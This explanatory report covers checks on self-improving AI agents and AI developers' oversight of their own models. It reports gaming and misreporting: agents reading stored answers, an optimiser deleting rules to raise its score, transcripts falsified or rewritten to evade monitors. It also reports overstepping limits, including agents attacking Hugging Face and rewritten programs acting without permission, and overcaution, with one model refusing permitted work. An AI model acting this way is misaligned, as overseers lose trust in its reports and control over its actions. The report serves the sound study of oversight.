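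Another counterexample is a skill that only reads reports. It passes its tests, and somebody later runs it with permission to delete files. Its text and hash haven't changed, but the tests no longer show that it can't do damage. Test evidence can therefore carry over to a use with fewer permissions, but not to one with more.

Keeping the list also takes work. Cho and Gupta describe an invoice skill with 12 checks, 3 of which depend on a tax library that has just changed. If each check costs k, repeating all of them costs 12k, while repeating only the 3 costs 3k + h, where h is the cost of working out which checks the change affects. Repeating only the 3 saves money only if h is less than 9k, so for a shop with 40 quick trials it may be easier to repeat everything. Cho and Gupta ran no experiments, and they accept that existing methods with the same information might lead to the same decisions.

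### An experiment with changing permissions

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a premise fails after an agent has improved itself. Each agent was a program that had to check permission before taking a protected action. A language model repeatedly rewrote the program to make these checks more efficient. One rewrite stored the answer and checked again only when the permission's version number changed, and it passed all the initial tests.

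The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Somebody could revoke that grant without changing the local version number, so a program that relied on the number would keep acting after it lost permission.

The study followed 72 sequences of edits, 24 by each of three models. When the rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs then in use from GPT-5.6 Sol began taking unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original program stayed correct in all 72 cases because it checked permission every time.

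Each system kept an archive of old programs and had to choose one for the model to edit next and one to run. Zhang and colleagues compared two rules for these choices, one that used the old test results and one that required a program to pass the updated tests. The table shows how many of the 72 final programs were unsafe. The independent tests combined events in ways that the updated tests did not.

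| Program to edit chosen by | Program to run chosen by | Unsafe on updated tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Updated tests | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Old results | Updated tests | 0 | 2 |
| Updated tests | Updated tests | 0 | 0 |

To make the running program safer, the system had to retest the program it was about to run, which increased the average number of test runs per sequence by 23%, from 439 to about 541. Retesting the program to be edited didn't make the running program any safer.

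Another experiment used existing search software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing programs. In 22 of 48 histories, the software kept using an unsafe program because it relied on old scores, even though the archive already contained a correct program. With refreshed scores and the same number of edits, no final program was unsafe on the updated tests. On the independent tests, 3 were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

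These tasks are small and artificial, and the researchers supplied correct new tests as soon as the rules changed. In the shop, somebody would first have to notice that the old tests were out of date. Still, the results show that finding a fault, and even having a repair ready, may change nothing if the program in use keeps its old score.

### Evidence that the shop can run again

It is easier to update evidence if the system stores it in a form that it can rerun. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVISKILL*, built a system that does this for edits to an agent's written skills. It works roughly as follows:

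1. A language model reads the agent's runs and writes evidence cards. Each card proposes a correction and identifies the steps of the runs that support it.
2. The system drafts an edit from one or more cards and keeps the links to them.
3. It restores the situation just before those steps and lets the agent try again with the edited skill.
4. Another model call compares the old and new attempts. It accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back for one revision.
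5. The system combines the accepted edits. They enter the official skill only if the whole revision scores higher than the current version on a separate set of tasks.

If the whole revision fails, the system replays each edit again on top of the official skill. Edits that pass go into a working version for further practice but stay out of the official one. The refund agent could similarly practise with the $500 rule while the live limit stays at $100. The system can also mark a card as stale after repeated failures in replay and stop using it to draft edits.

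Replay caught many plausible mistakes. All the edits came from real runs, but between 20.7% and 42.5% of them failed their first replay, depending on the benchmark. Removing replay lowered the GPT models' success rate by 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points. The full system had the best score in 14 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, on test tasks that it had not used to make or choose the edits.

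Zhou and colleagues also followed 96 edits that the system kept for practice after rejecting the revision that contained them, and 72.9% later entered the official skill. Accepting a later revision brings in all the practice edits still in the working version, so this is weaker evidence for the individual edits than it seems. Some could have entered because the others made up for them. The replay judge is also a language model, so for refunds the shop would do better to compare each replayed claim with the correct answer.

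### Review, rollback and expiry

If the $500 rule starts to fail, restoring the last version that passed its tests can also go wrong. Zhang and colleagues retested 72 programs after the permission change, taking from each archive the latest one that had passed all the old tests. Of these, 20 were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. The shop should therefore run the current tests on the $100 rule before restoring it, because that rule is also wrong if the returns policy now requires a person to approve anything over $50.

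Rejecting bad replacements is not enough either, because the program already running may be unsafe. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave two editing models the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 of the 84 attempts, every proposed repair failed its tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original restored safety. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. In an earlier trial with three other models, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed version, compared with 1 of 42 when the models edited the original.

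A system that falls back in this way can still improve. In a larger study without a rule change, systems that rolled back only to programs passing current checks ended with fully correct programs that cost on average more than 43% less to run than the original, not counting the cost of testing.

For the refund agent, the shop could set these triggers before the rule goes live:

| Event | Response |
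|---|---|
| The file's hash doesn't match, or the approval has already served once | The executor refuses to install the rule |
| Nobody answers a request for approval by its deadline | The request counts as refused, as in Jing's system |
| The returns policy, the payment service or the agent's permissions change | The evaluator repeats the affected tests before the next automatic refund over $100 |
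| Nobody can tell whether a change matters | The manager reviews the rule, and refunds over $100 wait for her |
| The live rule fails a current test | The executor restores an earlier version that passes all current tests |
| No version passes | Automatic refunds stop until one does |
| The approval reaches its expiry date | The manager decides again, using new trials |

The expiry date limits how long an approval stays in force after a change that nobody notices, like the one that ruined the backups. None of these studies measured how long an approval should last, so the shop must choose a period based on how much harm a bad rule could do and how quickly complaints arrive. The agent should not be able to extend its own approval or decide that a change doesn't matter.

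## When does separating the roles fail, and what does it cost?

Separating the roles fails when the approver relies on the proposer's account, makes the same mistakes as the proposer, or no longer reads the requests. It also takes computing time, adds delay, and can keep a wrong or outdated test in use. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to improve along with the agent.

### Agents that approve one another

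If the refund agent starts a helper to approve the $500 limit, the agent is still approving its own change, because the helper's only information about what the manager wants comes from the refund agent.

Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, lets a language model approve commands in place of the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a helper agent receives its task where a user's message would normally go, so any task looks as if the user had authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the task as the main agent hands it over, when the approving model can still see what the user asked for. Another check reviews the helper's actions when it reports back, but it only adds a warning.

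The approving model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad command. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and the tools' output made it worse at catching unauthorised actions. Without them, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

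L3M, by contrast, lets the agent answer its reviewer's objections. In tests by Eisenach and colleagues, the reviewer at first objected to about a third of the commands. When the agent defended a command, the reviewer then approved it about nine times in ten. The reviewer may have been too cautious at first, or the agent may have persuaded it to approve commands it should have rejected. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

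Both tests concern single commands, and there is little evidence on how often agents approve one another's rule changes without careful review. The shop can at least ensure that an approver reads the manager's own message and the protected log rather than the refund agent's summary of them.

### An evaluator that makes the same mistakes

Suppose 10 in every 100 rules that the refund agent drafts are bad, and the evaluator misses 20% of bad rules in general. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 2 bad rules get through. But if the agent and evaluator run on the same model and misread the returns policy in the same way, the evaluator might miss 80% of this agent's mistakes, and 8 get through. To detect the difference, the shop would have to test the evaluator on errors the agent really made, not on errors that people made up.

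Few studies have measured such shared errors directly, but a recent paper measured a related preference. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote and reviewed scientific papers, mostly using the same model, GPT-5.5, for both jobs. One automated reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

They call this self-preference. The ratio alone doesn't prove it, because nobody independently established whether the AI-written papers were worse. But the choice of reviewer clearly matters a lot. This reviewer accepted 64% of one agent's papers, while another automated reviewer accepted 1%.

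### People who approve by habit

Eisenach and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives the figure without saying how many users or prompts it covers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

If 97% of the commands were harmless, a careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

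Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would hardly have helped, since it would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the drop over a session suggests that approvers pay more attention to each request when they get fewer of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual commands. Some of those users presumably just wanted a different plan, but they must have read the one they rejected. Similarly, the shop's manager is a better check if she sees one rule change a month, with its trial results, than if she has to approve every $110 refund.

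Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

### Eleven failures of a language-model judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running agents that improve prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. The system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four components:

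- **The Critic** reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest new wording.
- **The Optimizer** drafts an edit from the diagnosis, but can't test or apply it.
- **The Teacher**, a language-model judge, grades the text of the edit.
- **The Orchestrator** is the only component with tools. It runs the checks and tests, and applies the edit.

The Orchestrator first checks each edit against fixed rules, such as a limit on the number of changes. It applies the edit only if it passes these rules and the Teacher approves it, and keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

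Wahi lists eleven kinds of evaluation failure, and several came from judges. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it would eventually run out of memory. Another judge failed an agent that had flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, because the agent had not flagged a stray semicolon. When an optimiser filled its explanations with terms that a judge favoured, the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

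Failures can also come from how the harness handles errors, rather than from the judge's opinions. In an early prototype, an edit replaced a judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The harness could then no longer read the judge's answers, so it silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores were closer to the human average than the other prompts' scores, so the system chose the broken prompt as the best.

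In another instance, agents found stored answers in their workspace and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access to those files. Wahi discovered this because the agents had given the expected answer to one case even though it was faulty and no honest analysis would produce it. PROCTOR now deliberately includes such cases, called canaries. The shop could add a claim for a $40 toaster with a stored answer of $417. An agent that pays $417 has probably read the answers.

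Four rounds of rewriting one judge's instructions did not make it agree more often with the reference scores. Requiring it to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 cases, so these percentages mostly measure agreement between two models.

### What the fixed checks caught

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals:

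| What triggered it | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the grading guide | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits in the first row, including one that lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests caught more bad edits than any rule that checked the edits' text.

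The total of 13 is too generous, because Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder, and the Optimizer's instructions had allowed more examples than the check did. Wahi also gives no count of bad edits that got past every check. All the models came from one family, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so the paper is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often PROCTOR prevents them.

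Fixed rules also can't detect where a number came from. The refund agent might propose a $500 limit because the returns policy sets one, or because the claims it failed in practice all happened to be just under $500. The limit is worded the same either way, but it is likely to hold for new claims only if it comes from the policy. Wahi leaves this judgement to the Teacher.

### The cost in computing, time and finished work

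Dividing the work among several models can use very few tokens (the pieces of text that models process). In one PROCTOR run with 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while the tests used about 45 million. A developer who wants to save money will therefore be tempted to cut the tests, even though they caught the most problems.

Reviewing individual commands adds relatively more overhead. In L3M, review increased model calls per attempt by about 85% and tokens by about 50%, and it delayed each reviewed command by a median of 8.6 seconds. The success rate did not clearly change, but the experiment had only 37 tasks, so it could have detected only a large effect.

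Restricting what an agent may do had a larger effect. Given three attempts at each task, L3M solved 41.7% when the agent could run any command in its sandbox without review, and 27.0% when the agent had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Claude Code with its permission checks off solved 59.5%, but L3M was an untuned first version, so much of that gap may be unrelated to permissions. Protection also stopped useful work in Jing's system, which refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

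### The case for evaluators that change

An outside evaluator can mark an agent's correct answer as a mistake. In one of Wahi's contract reviews, a fault in the software that loaded the answers marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the faulty answer and marked the agent wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to raise its score. Blocking the agent's access to the answers would have protected the error. The Infinity Machine's faulty verifiers were also out of the agents' reach.

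Even a correct test stops being useful once the agent passes all of it. If the current refund rule gets all 40 test claims right, no better rule can score higher. The test also goes out of date whenever the returns policy changes. Some work, such as writing a letter to an angry customer explaining why the shop won't pay, has no answer key. Iacob and colleagues make the same points about AI research, which has benchmarks for reviewing papers but none for writing them.

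Asking a person each time would solve some of this, but the agent could then change its rules only as fast as the person could review them. Ren and colleagues describe an early case, EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. If the refund agent drafted a new rule every night, the manager would have to judge it the next morning.

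### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

Iacob and colleagues let the evaluators evolve but not certify themselves. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and each entry also contains evaluators. It works in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and scores the agents' work.
2. The system also creates edited versions of the evaluator. It tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known human decisions or other objective labels.
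3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the old one on the anchor. The old one stays if they tie.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the replaced evaluator, and scores old agents again only when it needs them.

The comparison in step 3 favours evaluators with more evidence. If an evaluator got S examples right and F wrong, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a cautious estimate of its true accuracy. An evaluator with 18 right out of 20 scores about 0.73. One with 85 right out of 100 scores about 0.78, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy.

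The estimates can still be wrong. If each one is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, Q, and the system picks the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

With η at 3 percentage points, a replacement could therefore be up to 6 points worse than the evaluator it displaced.

The shop could use this design for its letters to customers. Staff would rate 200 old letters as good or bad, and a new grading model would replace the current one only if it matched those ratings better. The refund agent could edit the grading model but not the 200 ratings or the program that compares the model's grades with them.

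The table compares the system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed.

| Task and measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks: share passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming tasks: share passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing: average acceptance by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% at similar cost, 40.5% for the best writer |
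| Mathematical proofs: average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 at the matched budget, 4.33 for the best prover |

The programming results are the most convincing because the benchmark's own tests decide whether a program works. However, the DeepSWE percentages are consistent with as few as 28 test tasks, in which case the difference is two tasks.

No person read the papers. The strictest of the four automated reviewers accepted 1% of papers from the fixed-evaluator search and only 2% and 5% from the two evolved writers. The best prover also loses its lead over a human-designed program for such proofs when the system's own grader is excluded from the panel (4.03 against 4.08), and it earned full marks less often (48.3% against 55.0%).

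Replacing the reviewer reduced its preference for AI-written papers. Each time the system replaced the reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human papers, and agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But this reward treats every accepted AI-written paper as a mistake. Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

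The anchor has a similar weakness, because it tests the evaluator on old examples. The refund agent might develop a style of letter unlike any of the 200 rated ones, and the grader could be wrong about every letter in that style without losing any points on the anchor. Staff would have to keep rating new letters, which brings back outside review, though less often than if they approved every change.

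### SkillWiki: review without people by default

*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relies much less on outside checks. The system turns documents, scripts and records of past runs into skills for agents, and links each skill to its sources. Its own agents propose, review and release changes, and compare versions. By default this process runs without users, but they can step in at any stage, and their decisions take precedence. The system keeps old versions so that users can reverse a change.

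In a test of SkillWiki with 125 source items, 99 became candidate skills, and the system admitted all 99. Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that SkillWiki can produce skills from many kinds of material, but they did not measure whether agents performed better with the skills. The result is weak evidence of how well the review works, because the review may have received only good candidates or may not be filtering at all. Being able to reverse a change also helps only if somebody notices that the change was bad.

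### How much has to stay outside the agent's control?

| Design | What the system may change | What can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| PROCTOR | The agent's prompt | Fixed rules and repeated tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, their evaluators and the agent that edits both | Fixed scoring software and the anchor |
| SkillWiki | The skills, after review by its own agents | A user who chooses to step in |

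Wahi agrees with Iacob and colleagues that a language model's opinion shouldn't be enough to install a new version. But Wahi wants such a model only to advise, even after it has passed a test, whereas in the Red Queen Gödel Machine's paper-writing experiment, one model's verdicts are the writers' entire score for an epoch. That is reasonable if the model's accuracy on the anchor carries over to new papers. People could check this by grading a sample of new papers in every epoch, but Iacob and colleagues used only automated reviewers for this.

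The designs also differ over which changes need outside approval. L3M lets agents act without review when it can undo the effects or has limited them in advance, while Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Under either approach, the shop could let the refund agent reword its letters freely but leave the $500 limit to the manager, because the shop can't easily get a payment back.

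The program that grades the letters is a harder case. Changing it moves no money but affects every letter the agent writes afterwards. Under Iacob and colleagues' design, a new grader could automatically replace the old one after beating it on the staff's ratings. SkillWiki would leave the decision to other agents unless someone stepped in. No gate judges every change correctly, wherever it runs, so the shop also has to consider how soon it would notice a bad grader and how many letters would have gone out by then.

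## Who checks the records when an AI developer's own models do the work?

The developer does most of the checking, much of it with its own models. Outside reviewers have seen some of the records, but only for days or weeks at a time, and often in copies the developer selected. The refund agent's conflict of interest therefore also exists at the scale of a company. An AI developer's models write much of the code for their successors and help produce the evidence that those successors are safe.

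Anthropic has published the most about this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. But code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, started from the figure that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and although Claude checked his mathematics, no human reviewer did.

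Outsiders can't learn much more from published figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring that effect requires "direct evidence from within AI companies".

### An index of Claude's work, rated by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published some of that evidence as a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

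Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company arrived at these figures:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
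3. Claude studied how the tasks were done and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

A separate evaluator can still make the same mistakes as the agent, because both are Claude models. For instance, both might overlook corrections a person made in conversation and never wrote down. Claude probably also wrote some of the records, since it takes part in most of the work.

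The line between AL3 and AL4 matters a great deal because most of the work is just below it. If the evaluator wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 but made no other mistakes, and exactly 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, the true AL4 share would be about 19%. This error is less likely to account for the rise since February, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. It would have inflated the February figure too, unless little of the work had reached AL3 by then.

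An outsider who has only the published totals can't check any of the ratings, but somebody with access could check them with fairly little work. If outside raters drew 200 tasks at random and rated them from the original records, without seeing Claude's answers, they could estimate the AL4 share to within about 6 percentage points. They would also see which way Claude's ratings tend to err.

Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures using a public method, so that people can compare them over time and perhaps between companies. If each company's own model did the rating, a difference between two companies' figures could come from the raters. A common set of human-rated tasks would help to distinguish differences between the raters from real differences between the companies.

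The company also disclosed how it supervises this work. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screened each action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 out of more than a billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people received about 50 of them. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out which, somebody has to test the monitor on actions already known to be dangerous.

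### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had published such tests in April 2026, in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff were already using heavily for coding and research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether the model might do something on its own that leads to serious harm later. It examines six routes, including undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code and poisoning a successor's training data.

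For each route, Anthropic estimates how likely the model is to try it and how likely it would be to succeed. The first estimate is based on audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring during training and the experience of staff who used it. The second is based on tests of the company's monitors and security. Anthropic rates every safeguard against the six routes as weak or moderate. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

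Several moderate safeguards can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. It is less certain that the safeguards here do, because Claude models served as graders, scorers and monitors throughout the training and testing. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that these models covered for Mythos Preview. Its best evidence is that researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in the most important settings. They found a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't rely on a model's score. They saw few important misses by the models and no sign of deliberate false scoring. A grader might also make the same honest mistakes as the model it grades, and the random samples would help to reveal those too.

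The records themselves get less attention. Anthropic logs every run from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most evaluation runs, which allows later investigation "absent tampering". A tamper-evident log would let an investigator check for tampering instead of assuming there was none. There were also some simple ways to disable the system that monitors everyday use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that the model was unlikely to exploit them, partly because it didn't name them when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. The company's tests of how well the model keeps secrets are better evidence than that answer, because a model that planned to exploit a weakness would have a reason not to name it.

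Anthropic keeps its monitors apart from training, much as a developer keeps a held-out test away from a proposer. It doesn't train the model directly to satisfy them, although it does change the training when they find a problem. In an experiment that shows why this matters, researchers gave Mythos Preview transcripts in which a model had cheated on its task and asked it to rewrite them so that the training monitor would be less likely to detect the cheating. When Mythos Preview had a single attempt, the monitor still detected every tested kind of cheating often enough to rate it a severe problem. When it had up to ten rounds of attempts and could learn from the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the kinds of cheating dropped below that threshold. SEAL keeps its audit scores from the agent to prevent this sort of learning.

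The report also includes findings that weaken its own case. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, so training may have influenced what the model writes there. In one exercise, the audit failed to detect a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, although the monitors caught its harmful behaviour. Anthropic says its errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a later risk report, from August, lists further failures, including a case of unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources and no monitoring. These admissions make the reports more credible, but outsiders learned of the failures only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

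Human review is one of the safeguards most likely to change. In April, people reviewed code before it entered the shared codebase, and no critical part of the research relied on Claude without human checks. By June, The Next Web reports, human review had become the bottleneck. The company could hire reviewers, slow down, or let models approve more of the code. Letting models approve more would weaken the April argument.

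### Who reviewed the argument?

The public version of the Mythos Preview report omits some passages for security or commercial confidentiality. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team and technical staff could read them, and the company said some external reviewers would too. It planned to ask all of these reviewers whether the omissions were appropriate. A METR staff member had already spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitors that watch everyday use. Anthropic published the result, which was that the best strategy got past them almost every time.

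An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, received a fuller review, in which METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that another Anthropic report, from February 2026, doesn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR found that the report's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. That review doesn't cover Mythos Preview, but it shows that an outside reader can find faults in the reasoning, which is easier than finding out whether the underlying records are complete.

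### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators could and couldn't check. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyse the records.

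| What they needed to know | What they had | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents told one another | Over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board | Some messages went through other channels |
| What each agent did | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning | Most transcripts lacked a small part of the activity |
| Whether the transcripts were accurate | The transcripts themselves, about 7% of which contained faked tool calls | They found only small, obvious fakes and could have missed subtler ones |
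| Whether anyone had altered the messages | A copy that OpenAI made on 20 July | Agents had gained administrator access by 19 July, so edits were possible, though unlikely |
| Why the main model acted as it did | Its recorded reasoning | They couldn't run the model, which OpenAI had shut down |

OpenAI supplied the records, and the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves. The first set of about 285 transcripts left gaps, so they asked for more, and OpenAI later provided a much larger set. To check that set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Zhao recommends comparing two records in this way, but both of these came from OpenAI, so the comparison couldn't reveal anything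 missing from both.

The investigators also had too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced over a thousand pages. Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no case of it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one. Another developer's model would at least have been a different source of error.

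OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions in advance. The scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. To address this, the investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

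The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts to see whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The 20% figure isn't an estimate for agents in general, because these agents had joined the message board, many of them after receiving impossible tasks. Still, some agents will try to change a record when they think their score depends on it, and a few of these agents succeeded.

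The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These outsiders would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Wijk and colleagues could not do either for the main model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to a more permanent arrangement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. OpenAI also said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to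 The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Embedded evaluators could choose their own samples, do the blind rating of 200 tasks, and notice problems that nobody had thought to put in a report. But a pledge of access doesn't commit the company to protecting the logs. An employee's access may include permission to change things, which an auditor shouldn't have. The evaluators' organisations could also store the latest hash of each log every day, as the shop's accountant does. The evaluators will need the right to publish findings that the company dislikes.

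OpenAI has separately proposed safety cases. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, a safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview already takes much the same form. The format mainly helps reviewers by linking each claim to its evidence, so they know which records to ask for. It doesn't require those records to be outside the developer's control. A regulator could address this by requiring the developer to state who wrote each piece of evidence and whether the model could have changed it.

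### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires records, but it doesn't require that the developer be unable to alter them. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs described in Article 12, under their own control, for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone else to hold a copy. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Writing software isn't on the list, so the duties wouldn't normally apply to the agents that build an AI company's next model.

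Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor can ask who is able to edit the logs, which is more than Article 12 provides for. But an audit requirement alone doesn't stop a developer or its models from altering records before the audit. California's registry of auditors doesn't in itself oblige developers to keep records, let alone protect them. NIST's AU-9 control comes closer to protecting records, but an administrator authorised by the company could still edit the log.

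An auditor who arrives in 2028 can rule out later edits to a 2027 log only if someone outside the company stored the log's hashes in 2027.
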